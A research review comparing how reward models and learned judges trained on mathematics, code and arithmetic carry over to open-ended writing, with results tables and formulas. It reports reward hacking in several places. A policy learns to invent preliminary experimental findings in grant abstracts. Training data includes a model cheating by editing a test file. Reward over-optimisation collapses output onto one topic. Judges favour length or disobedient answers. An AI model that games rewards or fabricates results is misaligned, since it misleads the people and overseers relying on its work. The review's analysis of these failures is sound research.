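*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested process reward models that had been trained only on mathematics. The test used college-level multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, about 150 in each of 14 subjects. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote many solutions to each question, and the reward models helped to choose the final answer.

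The method of choosing affects how to read the results. Majority voting needs no reward model, since it simply takes the answer that most solutions reach. Weighted majority voting adds up the reward model's scores instead of counting heads:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $s_i$ is its score, which Zeng and colleagues define as the lowest score among its steps. Suppose three of five solutions answer A, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and two answer B, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks A. Weighted voting picks B, by 1.7 to 0.8. If every solution had scored 0.5, A would have won the weighted vote by 1.5 to 1.0. Uninformative scores therefore tend to reproduce the majority vote, and the gain over majority voting shows how much the scores add.

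The table gives the percent accuracy of majority voting over 16 solutions, and the gain in percentage points from weighting the votes with each of two public mathematics reward models. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic rollout labels and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM on expert labels.

| Subject | Majority voting | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
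| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.40 | +0.71 |

With 150 questions in a subject, each question counts for about 0.67 points, so the gain of 4.80 points in mathematics is about seven questions, and the gain of 0.34 in philosophy is about half a question. Physics and chemistry benefit, probably because their solutions contain a lot of calculation.

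Even these small gains somewhat overstate the quality of the reward models' scores, because weighted voting still benefits from agreement among the sampled answers when the scores are poor. Best-of-n selection relies on the scores alone, and with it the publicly available mathematics models did not beat plain majority voting in either of the groups outside mathematics, one of which contains physics and chemistry.

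A reward model might fail on law because it was trained only on mathematics or because the question format is unfamiliar. To separate these explanations, Zeng and colleagues further trained two copies of one of their mathematics models on equal numbers of MMLU-Pro questions, one on mathematics questions only and the other on questions from all subjects. The copy trained on all subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so familiarity with the format was not enough.

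Another comparison tests reward transfer more directly. The final version of VersaPRM started as a mathematics reward model and was then trained on all the subjects. A second version skipped the mathematics stage and started from an ordinary language model. The mathematics stage improved results in mathematics, but the two versions performed about equally well in the other subjects, including law and history. This comparison could have missed some transfer, because the later training on all subjects could have supplied the same benefit.

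That later training helped. In a headline comparison for law, where gains were larger than in the table, VersaPRM beat majority voting by 7.9 points, while Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM beat majority voting by 1.3. But a 70-billion-parameter language model, rather than a program, labelled the steps for the new subjects, and the researchers estimate that only about 75% of the labelled solutions were right. Adding deliberately corrupted steps brought no significant improvement.

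The philosophy questions in these tests have answer keys, like the mathematics questions, so a scorer gets credit for favouring solutions that end in the right letter, whether or not they argue well. A mathematics-trained scorer that fails at this would probably judge philosophy essays badly too, since that also requires knowledge of philosophy. Success would have been much weaker evidence that it could judge essays well, and Zeng and colleagues suggest open-ended problems as a better test of generalisation.

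Lee and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether another kind of reward model would perform better. They trained four kinds of reward model on all 14 subjects. The process models lost the advantage they had shown in mathematics, and the generative outcome model gave the most consistent gains. They then tested the trained models on separate benchmarks in science, medicine and law. The generative outcome model performed best on science. On medicine and law, both generative models clearly outperformed the scalar ones.

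They also trained a separate model for each subject and tested it on that subject alone. Scalar models did much worse than when trained on all subjects, while generative models lost only a little and sometimes improved. Data about biology and physics may help a scalar model score legal reasoning, which would be a form of transfer, but training on all subjects also means training on far more data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The results suggest that a generative model relies more on what it learned in earlier training. Generative models were also slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution to write out the checks, over a hundred times as long as computing a scalar score.

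### Checkers that have the reference answer

Models that compare a response with a reference answer transfer between subjects much more easily. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter generative verifier for subjects where fixed rules can't reliably recognise a correct answer. The verifier sees the reference and returns a probability instead of a yes or no. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with these rewards outperformed a general 72-billion-parameter model by 8.6%. The approach worked with references from experts, web users and other language models, and they report strong generalisation to seven benchmarks outside the training data.

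The reference answer helps explain this, because it makes the task much more similar across subjects. Someone who knows no chemistry can often tell that "sodium chloride" and "NaCl, i.e. table salt" are the same answer, but couldn't say whether either is correct without an answer key.

A test by Zeng and colleagues suggests that a model labelling solutions relies heavily on the answer key to recognise correct ones. Their 70-billion-parameter labeller had the reference answer in its prompt, along with definitions of good and bad steps. When it called a solution fully correct, the researchers agreed 83% of the time. After they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement on the same solutions fell to 7%. For solutions the labeller had called faulty, agreement fell only from 70% to 62%. The sample covered just 30 questions, and because the researchers removed the answer and the definitions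 together, the test can't show which mattered more.

This kind of checker can extend verifiable rewards to short answers in almost any subject, but its success is weak evidence about reward models for essays, because those models have to work without a reference answer.

### From mathematics, code and logic to chat and safety

In 2024, Mahan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between reward models trained on closed tasks and a model without that training. They trained the reward models on UltraInteract, a collection of pairs about mathematics, code and logic, and tested them on RewardBench, which covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. They reported results for reasoning separately from the other three categories. All the reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, which also served as the zero-shot judge without this training.

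On held-out pairs from UltraInteract, the explicit reward models, including the scalar ones, reached about 94% accuracy, against 68.8% for the zero-shot judge. But on RewardBench's reasoning category, the zero-shot judge reached 76.6%, while a generative model trained to give its verdict without reasoning reached 70.8% and the scalar Bradley-Terry model scored worse than random. Open-endedness can't explain the scalar model's failure, since these were still reasoning problems. The model had learned something about UltraInteract that didn't hold even for other reasoning pairs, as one would expect if it had learned a shortcut.

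A judge trained to write out its reasoning did much better. It reached 90.2% on UltraInteract, a little less than the explicit models, but 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning category, over ten points above the zero-shot judge. On chat and safety, the part of the test nearest to open-ended text, the zero-shot judge did best, with 78.0%, without any training on the mathematics, code and logic pairs. The trained judge scored 75.0%, and every other trained model did worse.

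Even the most successful method caused a small loss of three points, though one could call it a good result that such narrow training did so little harm.

The same method can improve judgements of chat and safety when the training pairs are general. Mahan and colleagues also used general pairs from UltraFeedback to train a judge that writes out its reasoning. It scored 81.9% overall on RewardBench, against 77.8% for its base model, and matched or beat the other models in every category. Since neither the method nor the base model prevented improvement on chat and safety, the closed pairs evidently lacked something that the general pairs supplied.

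The zero-shot judge was an instruction-tuned model that its developer had already trained on preferences about general conversation. A judge built on a raw pretrained model would start from a lower baseline, and training on closed tasks might then improve how well it judges chat by teaching it how to compare responses. A few hundred general preference pairs could probably provide the same benefit.

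### Why written reasoning might preserve generality

The linear layer of a scalar reward model is trained from scratch, so if all the training pairs are about mathematics, it can learn any feature that separates good mathematics from bad. A judge that writes its reasoning keeps the language model's own output layer, and its prompt still describes the task. In one of Mahan and colleagues' examples, the untrained judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. After training on mathematics, the judge can still consider these criteria when given a question about ocean animals.

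According to the underdetermination argument, the judge's criteria for open text come from the base model and the prompt, and training on closed pairs mostly doesn't change them. This would explain both the small loss on chat and the absence of a gain. Written reasoning preserves the judge's existing ability to assess chat, and the closed pairs contain nothing about chat that could improve it.

The training method also affects how well the judge generalises. In the successful version, the model writes several assessments of each pair, and training makes those that reach the correct verdict more likely than those that don't. Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on assessments from a model that had seen the correct verdict and worked backwards to justify it. This judge matched the successful version on held-out training data, but on RewardBench it scored below the untrained model, whether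 it was trained on UltraInteract or UltraFeedback. Training entirely on assessments by GPT-4, a much stronger model, had a similar effect. The resulting judge scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with about 77% for judges trained on their own assessments.

Mahan and colleagues hypothesise that borrowed reasoning fails on unfamiliar tasks because the judge can imitate it only on material like the training data. Later work by Lee and colleagues doesn't fully fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues' generative models learned from assessments by a separate 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, yet still generalised better than scalar models to medicine and law. Most of these judges had already learned to reason by imitating another reasoning model, so the borrowed style may have been less foreign to them, but the generative approach also did better with one judge that had no such training.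 The tests also had answer keys, and borrowed reasoning may be good enough for checking correctness but damage the looser judgement that chat requires, though neither study tests this.

### Scorers that prefer familiar-sounding text

The results of Clymer and colleagues look much more favourable to transfer. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing. Some were meant only to be extreme, such as mathematics to cooking, or Python to US history. The 84% on US history mentioned earlier is 87% of what the same model could achieve when trained on US history itself. By the same measure, a model trained on ordinary Python reached 96% on an invented variant of Python with altered rules.

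The researchers compared these scores with their baseline of picking whichever response the untrained model finds more probable. To measure what training adds, they define

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

where $S$ is the accuracy of the trained scorer on the new dataset, $Z$ is the accuracy of the baseline, and $T$ is the accuracy of a scorer trained on the new dataset directly. Averaged over the extreme shifts, standard fine-tuning achieved 0.07. If a scorer could reach 90% with direct training, this would mean that training on an unrelated task put it about six points ahead of a rule that only asks which text is likelier. Training did contribute something, but most of the impressive accuracy was available before it began.

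Other shifts were designed to reveal what the scorers had learned. After training on general instructions and knowledge questions, scorers were tested on prompts such as one to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. They often preferred the disobedient answer in capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the scorers had learned to recognise responses that sound like a certain kind of helpful, agreeable person on the internet, who would presumably take the $100, rather than to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

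Across all the shifts, the largest scorer agreed with the baseline more often (70% of the time) than it was right (66%).

It isn't clear why the two should agree, since a scalar scorer has a new output layer with no built-in bias towards probable text. Lack of ability doesn't explain the agreement, because direct training brought accuracy close to 100% on most of the datasets. Probability may have been a useful shortcut during training, since there are far more ways to be wrong than right. But scorers whose training data rewarded this shortcut more strongly were only slightly more likely to repeat the baseline's mistakes (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers also suggest that features common in pretraining text are easier to learn, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

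Such a preference could easily be mistaken for an ability to judge quality. In most of the datasets, one response is clearly competent and the other is clearly worse, often because a language model was told to write a bad answer that was hard to spot. Competent prose is usually more probable than incompetent prose, so a scorer that favours familiar-sounding text will rank these pairs correctly. It would help much less in choosing between a conventional essay and an original one.

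One of the 69 shifts comes closer than most to testing whether training on arithmetic carries over to essays. The reward model trains on mathematics, then predicts which of two comments on Change My View, a forum where people argue against each other's opinions, received more votes. Both comments are open-ended writing by people. This shift is one of 15 that standard fine-tuning handles badly, but a poor score on it is weak evidence about the reward model, because a student who tried a sample agreed with the votes only 61% of the time. Still, it is informative that transfer looked best where the wrong answer was detectably bad and disappointing where both answers were real attempts.

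These models were small by present standards, and larger ones might generalise differently. Between 3 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the extreme shifts rose with size, and faster than the baseline's. Accuracy on the probes didn't improve on average, and larger scorers repeated the baseline's mistakes more often. Other training methods gave modest gains. The best of them, which reads the verdict from a direction in the model's internal representations, scored 0.12 on the 15 hard shifts, out of a maximum of roughly 0.48. It was near or below chance on six of them.

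### Judges trained on closed and open prompts together

Later work has mostly stopped training general judges on closed tasks alone. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, 5,000 from mathematics problems and 17,000 from real users' requests to a chatbot. In the mathematics pairs, the worse response reaches a wrong answer. For the chatbot requests, a language model writes a distorted version of the request and answers that version, so the worse response is a reasonable answer to a slightly different question. The way each pair is made determines which response counts as better, but most of the tasks are open-ended.

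The judge writes its reasoning and then a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the known order. Whitehouse and colleagues describe this as turning judgement into a verifiable task. A match shows that the judge spotted the response to the distorted request, which is not quite the same as picking the response a reader would like.

Their tests include the two halves of the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, one based on people's votes and the other on correctness. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

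| Judge | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter Llama, untrained | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| The same size after J1 training | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama, untrained | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| The same size after J1 training | 66.3 | 72.9 |

The smaller judge improved by about four points on both halves. The larger one gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on human preference, which could be noise even with 10,200 pairs. The 70-billion-parameter version of EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with a different algorithm, gained 4.5 points on correctness and lost 0.3 on preference. The synthetic pairs helped a weak judge agree with people but barely helped a strong one, although over three-quarters of them came from open-ended requests. The larger J1 judge also rose from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench, but the researchers used that benchmark to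 decide which version of the model to keep, and its pairs don't come from people's votes in the same way.

People disagree with one another, so no judge could predict every vote, and the strong judge may have been near the highest achievable score. Other systems in the same comparison suggest that slightly higher scores were possible. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 68.0%, and a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on 237,000 pairs scored 68.3%. On correctness, R1 scored 76.5% and the scalar model scored 66.7%, well below the larger J1 judge. Two models can therefore be about equally good at predicting votes but differ widely in how well they recognise correct answers.

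The ablations in the body of the J1 paper vary the reward scheme, the wording of the prompt, and whether the judge sees one response or two, so they can't show whether the mathematics pairs improved the judge's performance on chat, worsened it, or had no effect. Finding out would require training one judge on the 5,000 mathematics pairs alone and another on the chatbot pairs alone, then comparing both with the judge trained on the full mixture.

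In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial substitute by changing how a judge reasons. In the "depth" style, the judge first solves the problem itself and then compares the responses with its own solution. In the "breadth" style, it collects criteria from several independent assessments and considers each in turn. They trained 8-billion-parameter judges on examples of each style and compared them with a judge trained on unstructured assessments.

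The depth style raised accuracy on correctness from 72.2% to 72.8% and lowered accuracy on human preference from 68.2% to 65.9%. The breadth style lowered accuracy on correctness to 70.2% and raised accuracy on human preference to 69.3%. A reasoning style that suits closed tasks can therefore make a judge slightly worse at open ones, even when the judge has lost no knowledge. This decline doesn't follow from the underdetermination argument alone.

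The depth judge recovered after reinforcement learning on 21,000 more pairs covering chat, code, mathematics, safety and instruction following. It reached 71.0% on preference, compared with 68.9% for the ordinary judge after the same training. The ordinary judge gained 4.2 points on correctness from this stage but only 0.7 on preference, an imbalance similar to the larger J1 judge's. Because the additional pairs included general chat, the recovery doesn't show that closed pairs alone would have been enough.

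## Reward-learning methods tried on arithmetic and then on open-ended writing

The experiments above applied a reward model trained on one kind of material to another. Method transfer requires only the training procedure to carry over, with a new reward model for each task. Bou and colleagues tested a procedure they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL) on multiplication, two other tasks with answer keys, and the abstracts of grants and research papers.

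### A judge that trains alongside the policy

RAL needs a set of prompts with one reference answer each. It uses no quality labels and no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy reads a prompt, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer.
2. The judge, a second language model, reads the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning. It outputs one token, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The probability of A is the policy's only reward, and badly formatted answers get zero.
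3. An algorithm called GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.
4. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on a batch that mixes reference answers with the policy's latest ones.

If the judge becomes too accurate, every answer the policy writes scores close to zero and the policy has little to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore stop updating the judge while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which is 90% for multiplication and 75% for most of the other tasks.

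The judge might learn to recognise style. Multiplication is a good first test because it leaves almost no style to learn. The judge sees only a whole number such as 1,702, with no tone, layout or phrasing that could reveal its author. It can still use arithmetical shortcuts, such as checking the last digit, but these should stop working as the loop runs. Once the policy always gets the last digit right, that check no longer separates its answers from the references, and the judge has to find some other difference. A fixed set of corrupted pairs doesn't change in this way, so a shortcut that works on it keeps working.

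### What an ideal judge would reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, study a close relative of RAL and give the standard formula for the best possible judge. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of reference answers and $\pi$ is the policy, that judge outputs

$$D^*(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}$$

A multiplication problem has one correct answer, so $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 1 for the correct product and 0 for everything else. If the policy outputs the correct product a quarter of the time, the ideal judge gives that product 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and every wrong answer 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so rewards of 0.8 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. An ideal judge would therefore train the policy on multiplication just as a verifier does.

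A judge can remain useful even as its accuracy at telling references from generated answers falls towards 50%. If the policy is right 95% of the time and the judge labels every correct product a reference, including the policy's own, the judge is only 52.5% accurate. The reward is still perfect, because only the 5% of answers that are wrong get 0.

The equivalence fails on open-ended text because there is no single correct abstract. $D^*$ is above one half for any text that is more common among the references than in the policy's output, so the reward favours text that is typical of the references. Such text is good only if the references are good, and only in the ways they resemble one another.

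### Results where a program can check the answer

Bou and colleagues trained without the verifiers and used them only for evaluation. Besides four-digit multiplication, they used Countdown-Code, where the policy must combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target and put it in a short Python file. In the third task, the policy must convert SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, into a chemical formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and C₂H₆O as a formula. The table shows the share of held-out problems solved (for Countdown-Code, the average reward from the task's checker), with model sizes in billions of parameters. "Imitation" is supervised training on the same reference answers.

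| Task (policy size) | Verifier as reward | RAL, small judge | RAL, large judge | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (0.6) | 0.938 | 0.861 (0.6) | 0.949 (4) | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code (1.7) | 0.858 | 0.718 (1.7) | 0.878 (32) | 0.449 |
| SMILES to formula (8) | 0.679 | 0.773 (8) | 0.816 (32) | 0.945 |

The margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.03, so on the first two tasks RAL with a large judge matches the verifier rather than beating it. The researchers also deliberately trained RAL for longer than the baselines. Even so, matching an exact reward with a learned one is a strong result for a method that uses no correctness labels.

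On the chemistry task, RAL clearly did better than the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a verifier gives every wrong answer the same score of 0. If all eight attempts at a molecule are wrong, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from them. RAL's judge scores a formula that is off by one hydrogen slightly higher than one that is wildly wrong, so the policy still gets a signal. An ideal judge would also give every wrong formula 0, so RAL seems to have benefited from its judge's imperfection.

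Plain imitation scored 0.945, higher than training with either kind of reward, so neither reward was needed on this task. Imitation's near-total failure on multiplication is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the researchers tested the imitating model with its reasoning switched off, and few small models can multiply four-digit numbers without intermediate steps.

The judge also had slightly more information than "reference answers alone" suggests. A stronger language model wrote the Countdown-Code references, and a program discarded any that failed the check. The judge's prompts described the multiplication references as exact products and spelled out the rules of a valid Countdown-Code solution. The judge still had to learn to apply these rules, which is most of the difficulty, but nobody could give it a comparable one-line rule for a good essay.

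Damani and colleagues got a much less encouraging result on another version of Countdown-Code. Their main method multiplies the judge's probability by a verifier's output, so an answer earns a reward only if it passes the check and also looks like a demonstration. For comparison, they trained on the judge's probability alone, which is close to RAL. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve. It did not improve on a bug-fixing task either, though there the policy learned to make small edits like those of human programmers. The researchers conclude that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness, which the demonstrations only imply.

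The size of the judge may explain much of the disagreement. Damani and colleagues started the judge as a copy of the policy, while Bou and colleagues got their best Countdown-Code result from a judge nearly 19 times as large as the policy. Bou and colleagues' small judges levelled off or got worse. But the studies differed in other ways too. In the less successful one, a tenth of the demonstrations showed cheating by editing the test file, and the policy started from a different model that had already trained on the demonstrations. An experiment that varied only the judge would show whether its size explains the disagreement.

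### Abstracts without a title

The first open-ended test prompts the policy to write a scientifically plausible research abstract without giving it a topic. The references are 5,000 real abstracts from medicine and biomedicine, and the policy has to learn the field from the rewards.

For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained a second policy against a judge whose weights stayed fixed, the commercial language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku compared each generated abstract with a randomly chosen real one, and the policy received a reward of 1 if Haiku picked the generated one as real and 0 otherwise. The researchers also gave Haiku the hint that the real abstracts were biomedical.

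The reward rose steadily while the abstracts converged on one topic. At the last checkpoint, 125 of 128 described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording varied, and they included scientific-looking details such as shell lengths and test statistics, but the topic was ecological rather than biomedical. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which continuing to raise a learned reward lowers the quality it is meant to measure.

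With a trained 14-billion-parameter judge, the share of biomedical abstracts rose towards 100%. Diversity fell at first, then returned to roughly its starting level.

The trained judge could prevent the collapse because its scores can fall when the policy repeats itself. A frozen judge scores each abstract separately, so it can rate the hundredth oyster abstract as highly as the first. A judge that keeps training learns that abstracts about oysters nearly always come from the policy. If 0.1% of real abstracts and 97.7% of the policy's were about oysters, the formula for the ideal judge would give them a score of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.977), or about 0.001, so repeating the topic would lower the policy's reward.

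The trained judge was useful partly because it compared the policy's current tendencies with the references, which no fixed scorer of single responses can do. Its scores are therefore relative to one policy at one moment. Freezing the judge after training and transferring it to another policy would lose this advantage, even on the same task.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, however, because the two judges also differed in model, in what they judged (pairs or single abstracts) and in the rewards they gave (binary or probabilities). A frozen copy of the 14-billion-parameter judge would have been a cleaner control.

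### Grant abstracts that experts take for real

In the harder test, the policy, Qwen3-32B, must write abstracts for the titles of research grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Bou and colleagues showed people who held or were working towards a biomedical doctorate a title with one real and one generated abstract, and asked which was generated. They put the same question to five commercial language models, none of which was the training judge. The table shows how often each group mistook the real abstract for the generated one. A rate of 50% would mean that the group could not tell them apart.

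| Writer | Human experts fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| Qwen3-32B after RAL | 55% | 35% |

The rise from 4% to 35% with the language models is far outside the margin of error, so training made the abstracts much more like real ones. The evidence from the human experts is weaker. Their 55% has a margin of 9 points either way, and if the figure for the untrained policy has a similar margin, sampling error alone could produce the 11-point difference between them. The experts' accuracy was already close to chance before the policy was trained. The language models still identified the generated abstract about two times in three, so they evidently detected differences that the experts missed.

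How often experts mistake a generated abstract for a real one also doesn't measure its quality. They made this mistake more often with an untrained 32-billion-parameter model than with Claude Opus 5, but it is hard to believe that the untrained model writes better grant abstracts. A more likely explanation is that Opus 5 has a recognisable style. Experts can spot a generated abstract as easily when it is unusually clear as when it is poor.

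A more serious problem is that the abstracts contain invented results. Bou and colleagues note approvingly that later abstracts build hypotheses on "purported preliminary findings", but the policy had only a title to work from. In one example, about acute kidney injury, the abstract claims that the applicants' treatment worked better in mice than the most advanced drug candidate. That abstract fooled all five language models and most of the experts who saw it. Unlike a wrong answer in multiplication, an invented result probably raises the reward, because real applicants report preliminary results and the judge has nothing to check them against. The procedure that trained the policy to multiply correctly also trained it to make up experiments. The researchers propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, which would at least give the judge a way to catch fabrication.

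When Bou and colleagues moved from arithmetic to grants, they also enlarged the judge to 235 billion parameters, seven times the size of the policy. They began to mix old outputs into the judge's training, so that it would not forget tricks the policy had stopped using, and computed rewards from a slowly updated copy of the judge. Their evidence that larger judges train better policies comes from the three tasks with answer keys, and they report only one judge size for grants. Success on arithmetic therefore guided the choice of a large judge for writing, but we can't tell how large it had to be.

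### Stories that resemble human ones and stories that win

Damani and colleagues measured resemblance and preference separately on the same stories. They trained on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each paired with an upvoted human story. Their "verifier" for this task is a language model, not a fixed rule, and it judges zero-shot whether a generated story is better than the human one. A different, stronger model made the final comparisons.

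A policy trained only to win these comparisons won most often, but its stories became less like human writing. More than half had an ominous tone and about 30% were overwritten, compared with 10% and almost none of the human stories. A policy trained only to pass as human stayed close to the human mix of tones and styles but won only slightly more often than before. Rewarding both raised the share of wins from 2% to 22%, nearly as high as the first policy's, and kept the stories varied.

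RAL rewards only resemblance, and that reward did little to produce stories that another model preferred. The judge model's preferences are not the same as a reader's, and a larger judge might have done better. Still, resemblance and the judge's preference each occurred without the other, which makes the grant results weaker evidence of quality.

Story writing also brought back shortcuts that multiplication rules out. When the judge read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as the judge and policy adapted to each other. Damani and colleagues fixed this by having another language model summarise every story under headings such as plot, style and tone, and showing the judge only the summaries. However, somebody had therefore decided in advance which features of a story should count, so the loop had not found them without help.

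### Which closed task predicts success at poetry

To learn whether success at arithmetic predicts success at writing, we need to compare several methods on both, because a single method that succeeds at both might simply be a good method or have been used with a strong model. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) provides such a comparison.

Their own method, RARO, also learns from expert answers alone. A single language model acts as both policy and judge. As judge, it compares an expert's answer with the policy's, writes out its reasoning, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. The policy gets a full reward when the judge picks its answer and a partial reward for a tie. Without ties, a policy that had become as good as the expert would be rewarded at random.

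On a version of Countdown where four numbers must make 24, RARO reached 54.4%, close to the 57.7% of a policy trained with a verifier. The gap was wider on DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, where RARO reached 57.5% and the verifier-trained policy 66.2%, both using a 7-billion-parameter model. Checking a Countdown answer takes a line of arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. A learned judge apparently falls further behind a verifier as answers get harder to check, which is a discouraging sign for using one on essays.

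Cai and colleagues then trained models on poems written by experts. GPT-5 rated each generated poem and compared it with the expert's, judging its literary qualities and how well it followed the prompt. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | DeepMath accuracy (%) | Poetry score (0–100) | Preferred to the expert's poem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 |
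| RL-Logit | 49.3 | 55.4 | 3.9 |
| Rationalisation | 48.6 | 57.7 | 5.1 |
| Imitation | 42.3 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 36.9 | 66.5 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 57.5 | 77.3 | 25.0 |

RL-Logit rewards the policy for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the policy. Rationalisation has the untrained model generate reasoning for each expert answer, then trains the policy to imitate both the reasoning and the answer. Iterative DPO repeatedly trains the policy to prefer the expert's answer to its own, using the implicit reward described earlier.

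RARO came first on both tasks, and did so again with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is better evidence for method transfer than any single pair of successes. The other four methods are evidence against it, because their order on DeepMath is exactly the reverse of their order on the poetry score. Some neighbouring scores are within the margin of error, and the reversal is less exact for the smaller models, but a developer who had chosen among these four by their DeepMath results would have picked the worst one for poems.

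Countdown would have been a much better guide to the poetry ranking. With the smallest model, imitation and iterative DPO reached about 40% on Countdown, rationalisation reached 12.5%, and RL-Logit reached 2.2%, barely above the untrained model's 2.0%. The four methods rank in the same order on the poetry score, apart from the near-tie between imitation and iterative DPO.

With only four methods, the match could be chance, but it has a plausible explanation. A DeepMath problem has one answer, so good reasoning makes that answer predictable. A Countdown problem can have several, and a request for a poem has countless acceptable responses. In both cases the expert's particular answer stays improbable however good the reasoning is, so RL-Logit has little to reward. Cai and colleagues instead attribute its failure on Countdown to a weak base model, and their experiments don't show which explanation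 is right. If the number of acceptable answers is what matters, we may learn more about methods for open text from a toy puzzle with many solutions than from serious mathematics.

The poetry results also depend on GPT-5's judgments, and experts' poems still won three out of four comparisons against the best policy's. A test with human readers would show whether the ranking holds.

### Corrupted reasoning as a guard against style

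In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that a judge should learn from "expert or policy" labels, arguing that these labels encourage it to recognise style instead of good reasoning. Their judge scores written reasoning, which has many stylistic cues, whereas RAL gives its judge the answer without the reasoning.

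Their method, R-AIRL, instead treats as good the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with an error inserted but the style kept. Good and bad examples now both include the expert's style and the policy's, so recognising the author is no longer enough to tell them apart. R-AIRL borrows the corruption technique used to make synthetic pairs and uses it to cancel out style.

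The resulting reward models help even on tasks they were not trained for. Fanconi and colleagues trained them on school arithmetic problems, medical questions and a broad set of multiple-choice questions, then used them to pick the best of 16 solutions written by another model. Their picks beat a random pick from the same 16 in all 18 combinations of training task, test task and base model. Reward models trained on arithmetic raised accuracy on medical questions by 3.0 or 5.5 percentage points, depending on the base model.

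This is reward transfer, but it may be shallower than it seems. On the arithmetic problems, reward models trained on medicine produced the same gains as those trained on arithmetic (12.1 points with one base model and 13.0 with the other). Their scores may have reflected something generic, such as whether a solution is coherent and complete. A random pick is also an easy baseline to beat. Zeng and colleagues compared mathematics reward models with majority voting and found much smaller gains outside mathematics.

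R-AIRL would be hard to apply to essays because it labels the policy's solutions good or bad by comparing final answers, which essays don't have. Without that comparison, all of the policy's writing would be labelled bad, and the judge could go back to scoring texts by who wrote them. The corrupted copies could still be used for training, but the judge might learn from them only to detect tampering, as Kamoi and colleagues feared for mathematics. Fanconi and colleagues list open-ended tasks among those they have not tested.

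### Learning who wrote a text

Recognising which model wrote a text can be a deliberate training goal. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) make it the whole first stage of training a reward model. They collect responses from many language models and train the reward model to tell whether two responses to a prompt came from the same one. This is the clearest case of training on exact synthetic labels without closed tasks, because the researchers know which model wrote each text, but the text can be anything, including stories.

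Their reward model, POLAR, takes a prompt $x$, a reference response and a candidate. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ come from one model and $b$ from another, training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

The first stage also uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the reward model learns to score a response higher when it was written by the same model as the reference, rather than when it is better. The loss contains no information about which model writes well. In the second stage, people rank three responses to each prompt. The best serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

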